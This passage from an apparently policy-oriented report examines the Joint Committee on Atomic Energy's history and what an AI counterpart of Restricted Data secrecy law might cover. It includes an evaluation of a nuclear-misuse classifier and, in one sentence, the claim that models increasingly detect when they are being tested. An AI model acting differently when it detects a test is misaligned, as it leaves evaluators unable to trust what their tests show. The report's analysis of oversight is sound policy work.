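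The committee also had more bargaining power because it controlled nearly all atomic energy legislation, and the Commission needed a great deal of it. The CIA wrote *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (released in 2005) in 1953 or 1954, when it was resisting a similar committee for intelligence. It noted that members of Congress had introduced more than twenty atomic energy bills in the previous two-year Congress, while the CIA had averaged less than one law a year. The agency argued that an intelligence committee would therefore have too little to do. The comparison also suggests that such a committee would have less to offer or withhold when it wanted information.

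The 9/11 Commission wanted a committee that could both authorise spending and appropriate the money, because the existing intelligence committees did not control appropriations. The Joint Committee did not control them either, but some of its members were present when the Senate's appropriators considered the atomic budget.

The weaker legal form of the intelligence committees' right to be informed explains less. The Joint Committee had its right by statute, while the two houses created the intelligence committees through their own rules. That difference might have mattered until 1980, when Congress also put the duty to inform the intelligence committees into a statute. The 1980 statute allows for the protection of sensitive sources and methods, a qualification absent from the sentence in the 1946 Act.

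The Joint Committee and the Commission wanted the same thing, and of the explanations for the committee's access to information, this one matters most for a secret AI project. The committee's members were committed to expanding nuclear power and weapons, and in its early years the committee generally defended the Commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Officials had good reason to confide in it, but they might confide much less in a committee looking for abuses, even if it had the same legal rights. The Joint Committee's access is therefore weak evidence that a more suspicious committee would get as much information.

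### The attempt to revive the model in 2004

The idea of an intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee dates from the 1950s, when Senator Mike Mansfield proposed one. The CIA note objected that control of an executive agency belongs to the executive branch, and that the armed services committees could handle the little legislation the CIA needed. It also warned of leaks, and blamed members of the Joint Committee for the hydrogen bomb secrets reported in that morning's newspapers. Ramey later complained that the executive branch itself leaked secrets when it suited its purposes.

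The 9/11 Commission took up the idea again in its final report of July 2004, which said that Congress should create either a joint intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a committee in each house that combined authorisation and appropriation. It wanted the committees to be small and their members to be able to serve indefinitely. Al Felzenberg, the commission's spokesman, said it chose the atomic committee as a model because that committee had "a lot of prestige" and "a lot of power", according to Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*.

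A senior Republican Senate aide told the newspaper that a joint committee would "weaken oversight, not strengthen it", and that nobody wanted to serve on the joint committees that remained. But those committees had little part in legislation by then, so their low standing is weaker evidence about a committee that could report bills.

In September, Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have kept Congress from adjourning until each house had adopted one of the two options. Two representatives introduced the same bill in the House. A working group of 22 senators also considered how to change the Senate's oversight. The Senate adopted changes to its committees on 9 October, but they did not include a joint intelligence committee. The main House and Senate bills to reorganise the intelligence agencies left it out too, and Congress has never created one.

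The Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could reproduce the Joint Committee's power by copying its structure, because a modern president might assert executive privilege where earlier ones had given way. It quoted the political scientist H. L. Nieburg, who thought the committee had succeeded because the executive branch was unable or unwilling to press an effective claim of its own.

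The service also noted that one party had controlled both houses throughout the committee's thirty years, so nobody knew how it would work in a divided Congress. The 1946 Act gave each house nine seats on the committee. If one party held five of the House seats and the other held five of the Senate seats, each would have nine of the eighteen votes. Since a motion needed a majority, neither party could pass one without a vote from the other. That might produce moderate decisions, but it might also leave the committee unable to demand a document or report a bill.

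Another doubt was whether other members would defer to the committee. Few members of Congress in the 1950s knew or cared much about atomic energy, and most followed the Joint Committee's lead. By 2004, many members knew about intelligence and terrorism, and almost all were interested in them. A new committee would probably have had to share its jurisdiction and its secrets, which would have made it less powerful within Congress. But better-informed members can also notice when a committee has become too friendly with an agency. The service also mentioned that risk, describing it as "group think" in a small panel that authorised programmes and confirmed the officials who ran them.

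The case for revival is that one committee can keep secrets better and act faster than several. Officials would report to one committee, so they could not exploit gaps between committees or give them different parts of the information. A single committee would also be clearly responsible if it missed something. Supporters could add that intelligence, like atomic energy, was important and technical enough to justify unusual powers.

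Congress could get some of these benefits without a permanent joint committee. The two intelligence committees investigated the September 2001 attacks together in 2002, and the Congressional Research Service later suggested that they could meet jointly at set times, for example to hold budget hearings or write their annual bill. Congress could also choose members from the appropriations and authorising committees, so that those who control spending would hear the same secrets as those who write the laws. Both houses could make these changes under their own rules, so the president could not veto them.

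## How the Joint Committee used its powers, 1946 to 1977

Green and Rosenthal, who studied the Joint Committee's first fifteen years, divided them into four periods. Members were fairly passive until late 1949, and then urged a willing but cautious Commission to expand, though their legal right to information stayed the same from 1947 to 1953. From 1955 to 1958 they fought openly with the Eisenhower administration. After that they had largely won, and the executive put up little resistance. Most of the evidence for the years from 1961 to 1977 comes from journalists and critics.

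According to the Congressional Research Service, in one early budget fight with the appropriators, the committee's members had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to win a compromise the Commission could accept. The committee held only one large inquiry in its passive years. In 1949 it examined Senator Bourke Hickenlooper's charge that David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, had mismanaged the agency, and the majority cleared Lilienthal.

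### The push for the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years before American officials had expected one. Edward Teller and some other physicists wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing it. McMahon, who was chairing the Joint Committee again, told Teller that the report made him sick. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes the three months of argument that followed.

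Several committee members had visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that month, and Teller had impressed them. The commissioners knew that McMahon planned to call a special session, so they sent Truman their views on 9 November without settling their differences. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control, and to develop the weapon if that failed. Lilienthal was about to resign, and Truman told him he wanted a successor who would not let the Joint Committee or the military take control of the project.

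On 21 November McMahon made his own case to Truman in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, which runs to about 5,000 words. He calculated that one Super able to destroy 1,000 square miles would do as much damage as about 143 existing bombs. He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He thought the weapon's opponents were inconsistent to call it uniquely terrible while doubting that it had much military value. If the Soviet Union built it first, he wrote, catastrophe was "all but certain". He urged Truman to take the question to the public, perhaps in a speech at the United Nations.

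McMahon's committee nevertheless discussed the question in secret. On 9 January 1950 McMahon read the scientists' report aloud to the members. On 20 January General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave them a detailed summary of the Chiefs' written rebuttal. McMahon told the press only that the committee had discussed national defence. Three days later the White House refused to let Oppenheimer's panel, which had written the report, see the rebuttal, because Truman considered it confidential advice.

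The commissioners testified on 27 January. After Lilienthal left to see the President, Representative Charles Elston pressed each of the others for his position. Senator William Knowland then asked how Lilienthal had voted, and Pike replied, putting on record that three of the five had opposed an all-out effort in November. Neither Pike nor Smyth would say whether he still opposed it. The committee was still drafting a recommendation when Truman approved work on the bomb on 31 January.

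The committee had more influence on the timing of the decision than on the decision itself. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service reports that it has received credit for the decision, but this overstates its role. The Joint Chiefs and the Defense Secretary also wanted the weapon, and the State Department was moving toward the same position. On the day of the decision, Lilienthal asked for a review of the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction before it committed to relying on them more. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, replied that pressure from Congress had become too great for delay.

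Truman told Lilienthal that a quiet examination would have been possible if not for Senator Edwin Johnson. Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, had mentioned the secret bomb on television in November while attacking scientists for leaking secrets.

McMahon was right that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb, but he overstated the American project's chances. He told Truman that success seemed highly probable, although Teller, the project's keenest advocate, had told him only that the chances were better than even. By the spring of 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had concluded from hand calculations that the design under study was "a fizzle". Los Alamos found a workable design in 1951 and tested it in November 1952.

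The episode also weakened the civilian agency that the committee was supposed to oversee. Lilienthal complained that since 1947 the Commission had never received the information behind the military's weapon requirements. At the hearing with Bradley, the members reasoned quickly from the military's premises to the conclusion most of them already favoured, and did not take up Lilienthal's complaint.

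The duty to inform the committee also had an unexpected effect, because a law that makes only one agency tell Congress everything gives other officials a reason to exclude that agency from their discussions. On 31 January officials were also planning a broad review of national strategy, which became NSC 68. Acheson's draft excluded the Commission's chairman from the review, partly because the Commission would have to keep the Joint Committee fully and currently informed. Smyth agreed that this might make it hard to claim executive privilege. In 1954 Congress reduced the problem by extending the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work, but not to the State Department or the White House staff.

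### Anderson against Strauss

Strauss returned to the Commission as its chairman in 1953 and also became President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy. He cited the second job as a reason to withhold information from Congress, arguing that he could not advise the President confidentially if he had to share the advice. Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who took over the Joint Committee in 1955, believed that Congress should take part in the work of executive agencies. The two men already disliked each other, partly because Strauss had not supported Oppenheimer when Senator Joseph McCarthy questioned his loyalty.

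Party rivalry does not explain the whole dispute. In August 1954, when Strauss's fellow Republicans ran the committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1954) wrote to him about a report on the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, held in the Marshall Islands on 1 March, whose fallout had injured islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The writer had been told that the Commission had given the report to the State Department to pass on to the United Nations. If the committee learned of such a report second-hand, the Commission was not keeping it "currently" informed in any useful sense.

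A more serious dispute arose in 1956 over a reactor planned near Detroit. The Commission's own panel of safety experts said it did not have enough information to be sure that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The Commission offered the committee the panel's report only on condition that members keep it confidential, and then issued a construction permit. Anderson was furious. In 1957 Congress gave the panel a permanent legal basis and required it to publish its reports on proposed reactors. This was probably the committee's best use of its powers, because its members responded to a dispute over their own access by securing access for the public.

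The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law through which the committee made reactor safety more public, also limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Congress wanted companies to build reactors, and many would not do so while a single accident could ruin them.

Members also wanted reactors built faster than the administration did. The Online Books Page's catalogue *More about United States. Congress. Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* lists five days of hearings in May 1956 on accelerating the civilian programme. The committee's Democrats backed a bill for the government to build large power reactors, which Strauss and the administration preferred to leave to private companies. The Senate passed the bill, but the House rejected it, one of the committee's few clear defeats. The members had not been united behind it. Green and Rosenthal found that Congress almost always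 followed a united committee, even when the administration strongly objected.

Strauss resisted the committee for several years with Eisenhower's support, but in 1958 he declined the President's offer of another term. His successor, McCone, had to reassure the senators before they would confirm him. Although he headed an executive agency, McCone then supported the committee's programmes even when they conflicted with Eisenhower's budget policy.

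Anderson opposed Strauss again when Eisenhower nominated him as Secretary of Commerce. Anderson testified before the committee considering the nomination and made charges against Strauss. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists called this unusual but not rare, and reported that the dispute was front-page news in Washington. In June 1959 the Senate rejected Strauss by 49 votes to 46.

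The statute set no penalty for officials who withheld information from the committee, but the Senate penalized Strauss anyway. The penalty came late and depended on Anderson's persistence and a large Democratic majority in the Senate, neither of which a future overseer could count on. Still, it gave later chairmen of the Commission good reason to keep the committee informed.

### The fallout hearings

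The Commission published a general account of Bravo's effects in February 1955, eleven months after the test. Strauss maintained that the government had disclosed information as it learned it. In 1957 and 1959, a subcommittee led by Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, questioned scientists at length about fallout in public hearings.

The Atomic Energy Commission employed many of the people who understood the subject. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy planned one set of hearings, apparently on fallout, it listed seven scientists to invite from the Commission's laboratories, including Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. It also offered to print any written statement the Commission submitted on one of the topics. This gave the Commission a strong voice in the hearings, but they would have been much less informative without its scientists.

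Members did make useful facts public. In 1959 they released a Defense Department finding that fallout was descending from the stratosphere faster than the Commission had estimated. Fallout that descends sooner is more radioactive when it reaches the ground because it has had less time to decay. In June the subcommittee took another five days of testimony on the effects of a nuclear war on people and the environment, and the committee published a summary.

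The hearings did not settle the main scientific dispute. The Federation's newsletter reported in May 1959 that scientists still disagreed about whether radiation was harmless below some dose. But outsiders could now follow the disagreement and judge official reassurances against it. The hearings are the best evidence that a committee with access to secrets can help the public, though they were somewhat exceptional. Fallout landed on everyone, and scientists outside the government could measure it themselves, so the Commission could not have kept the subject to itself for long.

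### Sharing decisions with the Commission

Green and Rosenthal found that the committee's members shaped policy mainly by joining in the executive's deliberations and seldom needed to legislate. The members disregarded budget ceilings that would have ruled out programmes they wanted and ignored the executive's usual procedures for coordinating policy. A reference work quoted by the Congressional Research Service compares the Commission of this period to an operating board that took its policy from Congress.

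Representative Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in a 1960 speech that its members and the commissioners had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what. He wanted a law to settle the question. Sharing decisions this way makes oversight difficult, since people who helped to make a decision are badly placed to investigate it afterwards.

The committee was good at stopping officials from hiding information from it. It did not always succeed, as Strauss showed, but an official who withheld information could expect a long fight with people who controlled his legislation and his confirmation. The committee was also good at preventing delay. Its members helped save the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile Navy leaders, and promoted nearly all of the early civilian power programme. Green and Rosenthal concluded that without the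 committee the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology.

That counts as success only if the extra spending was worthwhile. The submarines worked very well, but the nuclear-powered bomber, which members also promoted, did not. President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, after about fifteen years of work and roughly a billion dollars. The Joint Committee's members had mostly asked why the bomber was taking so long, while an ordinary committee might have asked earlier whether it was worth building.

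Safety suffered from the same bias, although the members did not ignore it. Walker (1997) lists the committee among the groups that played a significant part in developing safety policy, and the 1957 publication rule was an improvement. But any strict safety requirement could slow a programme that the members wanted to speed up. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many of its safety systems. The committee held its hearing on the fire nearly six months later, on 16 September, according to The Online Books Page.

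### Was the committee captured?

In 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigned for open government, published *Stacking the Deck*, a 38-page study that called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics in both parties said that members listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology abroad.

*Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, the trade magazine POWER's extract from a very hostile book, describes an "iron triangle" of the committee, the Commission and the industry. According to the book, when a president tried to redirect or close a failing programme, the Commission turned to the committee and the companies for help. Committee members also allegedly steered spending to their own states and districts.

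People moved between the committee, the Commission and industry. James Ramey, who defended the committee's powers in the paper discussed earlier, was a lawyer for the Commission before he joined the committee's staff in 1956 and became its executive director. Kennedy nominated him to the Commission in 1962, and he served until 1973. A newspaper later called him the Commission's most influential member of the previous decade. According to POWER, Holifield, who chaired the committee several times, lobbied for the reactor manufacturer General Electric after he left Congress.

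These careers are suggestive, but a shortage of cleared experts could also explain them. Few people understood atomic energy and held the necessary clearances, so the same experts would probably have moved between the few places that needed them even if everyone had behaved well. Secrecy makes the shortage worse, because a committee cannot easily hire a critic who has never worked inside the secret programme.

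Calling the committee "captured" also gets the order of events wrong. Members were enthusiastic about atomic energy in 1949, before any private nuclear power industry existed to influence them. In 1956 the Democrats among them wanted the government to build reactors despite opposition from private utilities. They fought the Commission for years, though, as POWER points out, usually because they thought it was too slow. Green and Rosenthal regarded this "positive sense of mission" as the essence of the committee.

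The members' commitment to the programme was therefore their own and did not simply come from the industry. This made little difference to a citizen worried about a nearby reactor, but it matters more to anyone designing another committee. Rules against lobbying and job-switching would have addressed Ramey's and Holifield's later careers, but they would not have put anyone on the committee who doubted that the country needed more nuclear power.

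### The rest of Congress

Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had been the first Secretary of the Air Force and then served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years. He was also a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee. Yet he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were, or even how the Pentagon bought them. The military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept weapons overseas. Symington got the answers by joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

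He was shocked by the committee, which seemed to him much too close to the Commission and the Pentagon. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and wanted billions of dollars for more nuclear ships.

The military shared the blame for Symington's ignorance, since it had turned down his subcommittee's request. But the Joint Committee guarded its near-monopoly on Restricted Data within Congress, because other members could hardly challenge a committee that knew so much more than they did. Green and Rosenthal found that Congress had less choice among competing ideas as a result. Many important questions never reached public debate, because the committee and the executive had already settled them in private. Green and Rosenthal described the committee as largely free of control by Congress.

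The committee's weakest point as a check on secrecy was that its members, who had every reason to demand information from the executive for themselves, had almost no reason to make it available to anyone else. Fallout was one exception. Another was *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control*, a collection of technical and background information that the committee's staff published in 1950, though only after Truman had made his decision on the hydrogen bomb.

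The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) records that Symington sponsored the 1974 bill requiring the committee's members to report every year to both houses. This modest remedy came in the committee's twenty-ninth year. A report to the whole Congress could not include the secrets that Symington had gone to the committee to learn.

### John Wheeler's lost document

There is a reasonable argument for sharing secrets with few people. In January 1953 John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb, lost several pages of secret material about it on an overnight train to Washington. The Joint Committee's staff had asked him to check the pages, which came from a history of the bomb that they were compiling, partly to show who had delayed the weapon. The FBI searched for the pages but never found them.

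*Notes for Chapter Eleven*, from the source notes to the later book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites an "H-bomb Chronology" in the committee's files, which is probably the same history. Eisenhower, who had just taken office, rebuked the commissioners over the loss, even though the pages had come from Congress.

The committee's staff had created this risk by collecting scattered secrets in one narrative, partly to win an argument about the past. A rule limiting what the staff could copy or send outside its offices would have helped, without restricting what members could learn.

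The incident is weaker evidence against informing Congress at all. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union some of the most valuable secrets of the wartime bomb programme, worked inside Los Alamos. Wheeler was also a cleared scientist from the weapons programme, and he could have lost one of the programme's own documents on the same train. Every additional reader adds some risk, but nobody has shown that the committee's readers were more dangerous than the Commission's.

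### Dixy Lee Ray and the end of the committee

Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, became chair of the Commission in 1973. Until then the committee had insisted on the final say over any reorganisation of the Commission's staff, but Ray reorganised it without seeking the committee's approval. Among other changes, she moved research on reactor safety out of the division that developed reactors, so safety researchers no longer answered to the people promoting the designs.

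Some members and their staff were angry, but others admired her for it, and the reorganisation stood. A 1975 study that the Congressional Research Service quotes attributes the outcome to the split on the committee, because a chairman with enough support inside the Commission could defeat divided members. The committee's weakness probably helped safety in this case.

The members were losing their common purpose by then. Some had begun to worry about reactor accidents and public health, and some wanted the committee to cover energy in general, which others resisted. The 1974 reorganisation abolished the Commission, and that same year the House gave one of its own committees a share of nuclear oversight. Common Cause's attack followed in 1976.

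The House's Democratic majority effectively ended the committee's power in January 1977. According to a newspaper article of 5 January, liberals wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power and pay more attention to the environment, public health and the spread of nuclear weapons. (The Congressional Research Service quotes this article as if it described the final vote in August.) Neither leaks nor a failure to uncover executive wrongdoing seems to have been a reason for abolishing the committee.

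The formal abolition took most of the year. The Senate passed its bill on 31 March. The House amended and passed it on 5 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day, according to the legislative history printed with the law. President Carter signed it on 20 September.

The law gave the Joint Committee's records to the House and Senate committees that took over its subjects. If more than one committee had jurisdiction over a record, each could ask for a copy. Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning the size of the arsenal. That committee could now request the records under its jurisdiction.

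## What an AI counterpart of Restricted Data would cover

Congress abolished the Commission and the Joint Committee in the 1970s, but the definition of Restricted Data is still law, and it makes no exception for information that a machine produces. If an AI model generated a workable design for a nuclear weapon today, its developer could be in violation of the Atomic Energy Act. A statute that made AI research itself secret would restrict much more private work, and the extent would depend mainly on how Congress defined what was secret.

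### Bomb designs in AI models

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the explanation draws only on public sources. On the born secret reading, it doesn't matter who or what assembled the information. Their human example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design a bomb on paper in 1976. The government then classified his work. A model with a good undergraduate's grasp of physics could produce a similar design for anyone who asked.

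The developer's position depends partly on whether it publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter the model's answers, so only answers that get past the filter are a problem. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without the filter. Zhang and Henderson therefore suggest that open weights, or at least the part holding the nuclear information, might themselves be secret from the moment training stored the information there.

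The narrower version looks impractical because nobody can yet reliably identify which of a model's weights hold a given piece of knowledge. The broader version fits the Act fairly well, since publishing a file communicates its contents.

A conviction also requires intent, or "reason to believe" that the information will do harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that developers have supplied evidence against themselves by publicly warning about nuclear risks, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in October 2024. If courts accepted that argument, a company that tested its models and published its concerns would face more legal risk than one that did no testing.

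All this is untested. For example, the Energy Department's rule is that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private work, and nobody has settled how that would apply to a model that produces millions of different answers.

The Act might have a large effect even if no one is prosecuted under it. Zhang and Henderson think it may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, such as parts of a 2024 California bill, because it has no clause preserving them. Congress would have to decide whether an AI secrecy statute should also override state AI safety laws.

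### Checking a model for nuclear secrets

A developer cannot easily tell on its own whether its model breaks this law. Only someone who knows the real design can tell whether an answer is right, and telling the developer's uncleared staff would disclose Restricted Data. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and Anthropic have found a partial solution.

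The testing began in 2024, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025). NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it.

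Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. The tests used more than 300 invented prompts, and the NNSA checked the results (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). By August 2025 the classifier was running on a limited amount of Claude's traffic (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

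BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* adds that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of weapons queries and raised no false alarms. If all these figures come from the same test, about three-quarters of the prompts were weapons queries and only 70 or so were harmless. Zero false alarms in 70 attempts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around 4 percent. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is harmless, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real cases. The test results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in ordinary use.

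The arrangement is voluntary, and it helps only with models that stay on the developer's computers. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could copy it. Zhang and Henderson accept that informal contacts with the government may suit a handful of large companies, but they want official thresholds and a clear procedure for smaller ones. They also wonder whether controlling information is the right tool once an ordinary person's AI model can reconstruct the secret. Phillips made a similar point in 1976, saying he wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards.

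### Three definitions of an AI secret

The Act applies to an AI model only if the model contains nuclear information. It does not cover a new training method, or a model that is very good at hacking but contains no nuclear information. An AI secrecy statute would need its own definition of restricted information, which Congress could base on subject, artefact or capability. The table applies each definition to a published paper on model architecture (such as the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models), a private laboratory's unpublished training method, and the weights of a frontier model.

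| Definition | Published architecture paper | Unpublished training method | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: all data about how to train general-purpose models | Secret, unless Congress exempts published work | Secret as soon as an employee thinks of it | Doubtful, since weights are a product of training and reveal little about the method |
| Artefact: the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing | Not secret | Not secret | Secret once training passes the limit |
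| Capability: anything that would greatly help someone build a system with listed dangerous abilities | Depends on effects that may take years to appear | Secret if it works at scale, which only the company knows | Secret if tests find the abilities |

Congress defined nuclear secrets by subject in 1946, when a government project had produced most of the important data. AI research, by contrast, already has a vast public literature. An AI statute that also defined secrets by subject would have to exempt published work, but a new paper on the same topic would be secret as soon as it was written.

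The artefact definition is much clearer, because a company knows what it has trained and roughly how much computing it used. It would also disrupt business least, because many developers already keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. The burden would fall mainly on developers who publish theirs.

Any limit based on training computation goes out of date as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A limit low enough to allow for this would cover many existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more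 than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them.

A capability definition comes closest to what people fear, but it is hard to apply. By one estimate, the transformer saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress, and its inventors could hardly have known that when they published. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Tests of finished models are unreliable too, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

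If Congress combined a capability definition with secrecy from birth, researchers could break the law with no way to know beforehand. Requiring an official ruling before secrecy begins would remove most of that unfairness, but someone could publish before the ruling.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison with nuclear secrets holds in part. Nobody can take back a bomb design or a set of model weights once it has been published. Few enough people also work at the frontier of AI to make secrecy conceivable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the work.

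In 1946 the government owned the plants, the material and most of the data, so the Act largely protected the government's own secrets. By contrast, private companies own the leading AI models and the methods behind them. Classifying a method could stop its owner from licensing it or from hiring people without clearances to work on it, and the owner would want compensation.

The Invention Secrecy Act promises payment to inventors whose patent applications the government makes secret, but its record is discouraging. Over forty years the armed services' patent board requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders, but the House Committee on Government Operations heard in 1980 that inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, ten of which had ended in denial. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real" and found that no court had ever reviewed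 whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

Nuclear weapons also had one lawful customer in the United States, whereas millions of people use AI models at work. Commercial use need not reveal a training method, since customers see only the model's answers. But the method could still leak through engineers who change jobs, investors who want to know what they are buying, and foreign staff and partners. Congress loosened the nuclear rules to let industry in in 1954, eight years after passing the first Act, whereas an AI statute would have to accommodate an industry from the start.

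The most important difference is probably that AI has no bottleneck like fissile material. A thief with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so nuclear secrecy was never the only barrier. Advanced chips are a partial substitute, because training the largest models takes thousands of them, but research takes far fewer. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the advances with less computing power than eight H100s, a standard AI chip. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Controlling AI would therefore depend more on secrecy than controlling the bomb did, and that secrecy would be harder to enforce.

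AI secrets also lose their value faster than nuclear secrets. A warhead design from 1950 could still help a country that has no warhead, which is the best argument for the rule that Restricted Data is never declassified automatically. A training method may give its owner a lead of only months before competitors find it or something better. Permanent secrecy would therefore suit training methods poorly, though model weights could stay dangerous for longer.

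### The NSA and private cryptography

Cryptography is a closer precedent on most of these points. The work is mathematical, needs no rare material and has obvious commercial uses. Governments had dominated the field for decades when academics and companies took it up in earnest in the late 1970s. The NSA had little power over them. Export rules covered equipment and some technical data sent abroad, and the Invention Secrecy Act applied only to people who sought patents. President Carter's classification order barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it.

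In 1978 Admiral Bobby Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director and indicated that the agency would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. In a speech the following January, he said he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptographic work inside the United States. He feared that scholars would rediscover methods the NSA used to break foreign codes, and that its targets would then improve their codes. Publication might also weaken the devices that protected American messages. He did not want to stop private research and said any limit on domestic publication needed great caution.

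The NSA's use of its existing powers shows how such authority might have worked. It obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. After press coverage of the case, a new NSA review committee found the order unwarranted because the material was already in the open literature. Officials disagreed about a second invention, a radio scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners. Inman chose secrecy, explaining that the agency should "err on the side of national security" when uncertain, although Carter's rule for ordinary secrets was to favor openness in cases of doubt.

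Funding was another way to gain control. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant. The foundation told him it would fund only the part of his proposal that did not interest the NSA. A day later Inman telephoned and offered NSA funding. Adleman did not want it, because he feared the agency would classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected. His colleague Ronald Rivest worried about where cryptography ended. Adleman's work concerned what makes any computation hard or easy, and if that counted as cryptography, so might much of basic computer science. A statute covering "training methods" would similarly risk covering much of statistics and optimisation.

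Congress never gave the NSA the authority Inman wanted. RSA and related methods went on to protect online banking and shopping, uses that an official weighing national security in 1978 would probably have undervalued. Inman may also have been right that open research helped foreign governments protect their messages, but outsiders cannot measure that loss. The case is therefore much better evidence of the benefits secrecy would have blocked than of the harm it would have prevented. The NSA still could not order a halt to such research in 2026, when it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work.

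### Algorithms, weights and free speech

Encryption also led to the court case that lawyers rely on most when thinking about AI code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to export an encryption program he had written as an academic project. The courts sided with him, treating code that people read and discuss as a form of expression. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the case to predict how courts would treat AI, but note that it is not binding because the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could rule.

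They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They think weights probably lack this protection, since nobody uses billions of numbers to convey an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The appeals court in Bernstein's case did not extend protection to object code. Critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court cannot separate its function from expression. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

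If Mark and Scher are right, a definition by subject would restrict the material with the strongest legal protection, while a definition by artefact would restrict the material with the weakest. They conclude that using a research classification scheme to block publication would be a classic prior restraint, lawful only if publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI of the kind that made the bomb's danger plain. The ban on Morland's article probably failed the harm test even though the bomb's destructiveness had already been demonstrated. A paper on training efficiency is further removed from any disaster, because someone would still have to use the method to build a system, and that system would then have to do harm.

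Requiring a licence to release model weights would be easier to defend in court than secrecy from birth. Courts accept licensing schemes that affect speech if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Secrecy from birth would lack most of these safeguards, because it applies without any official decision that a judge could review. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons.

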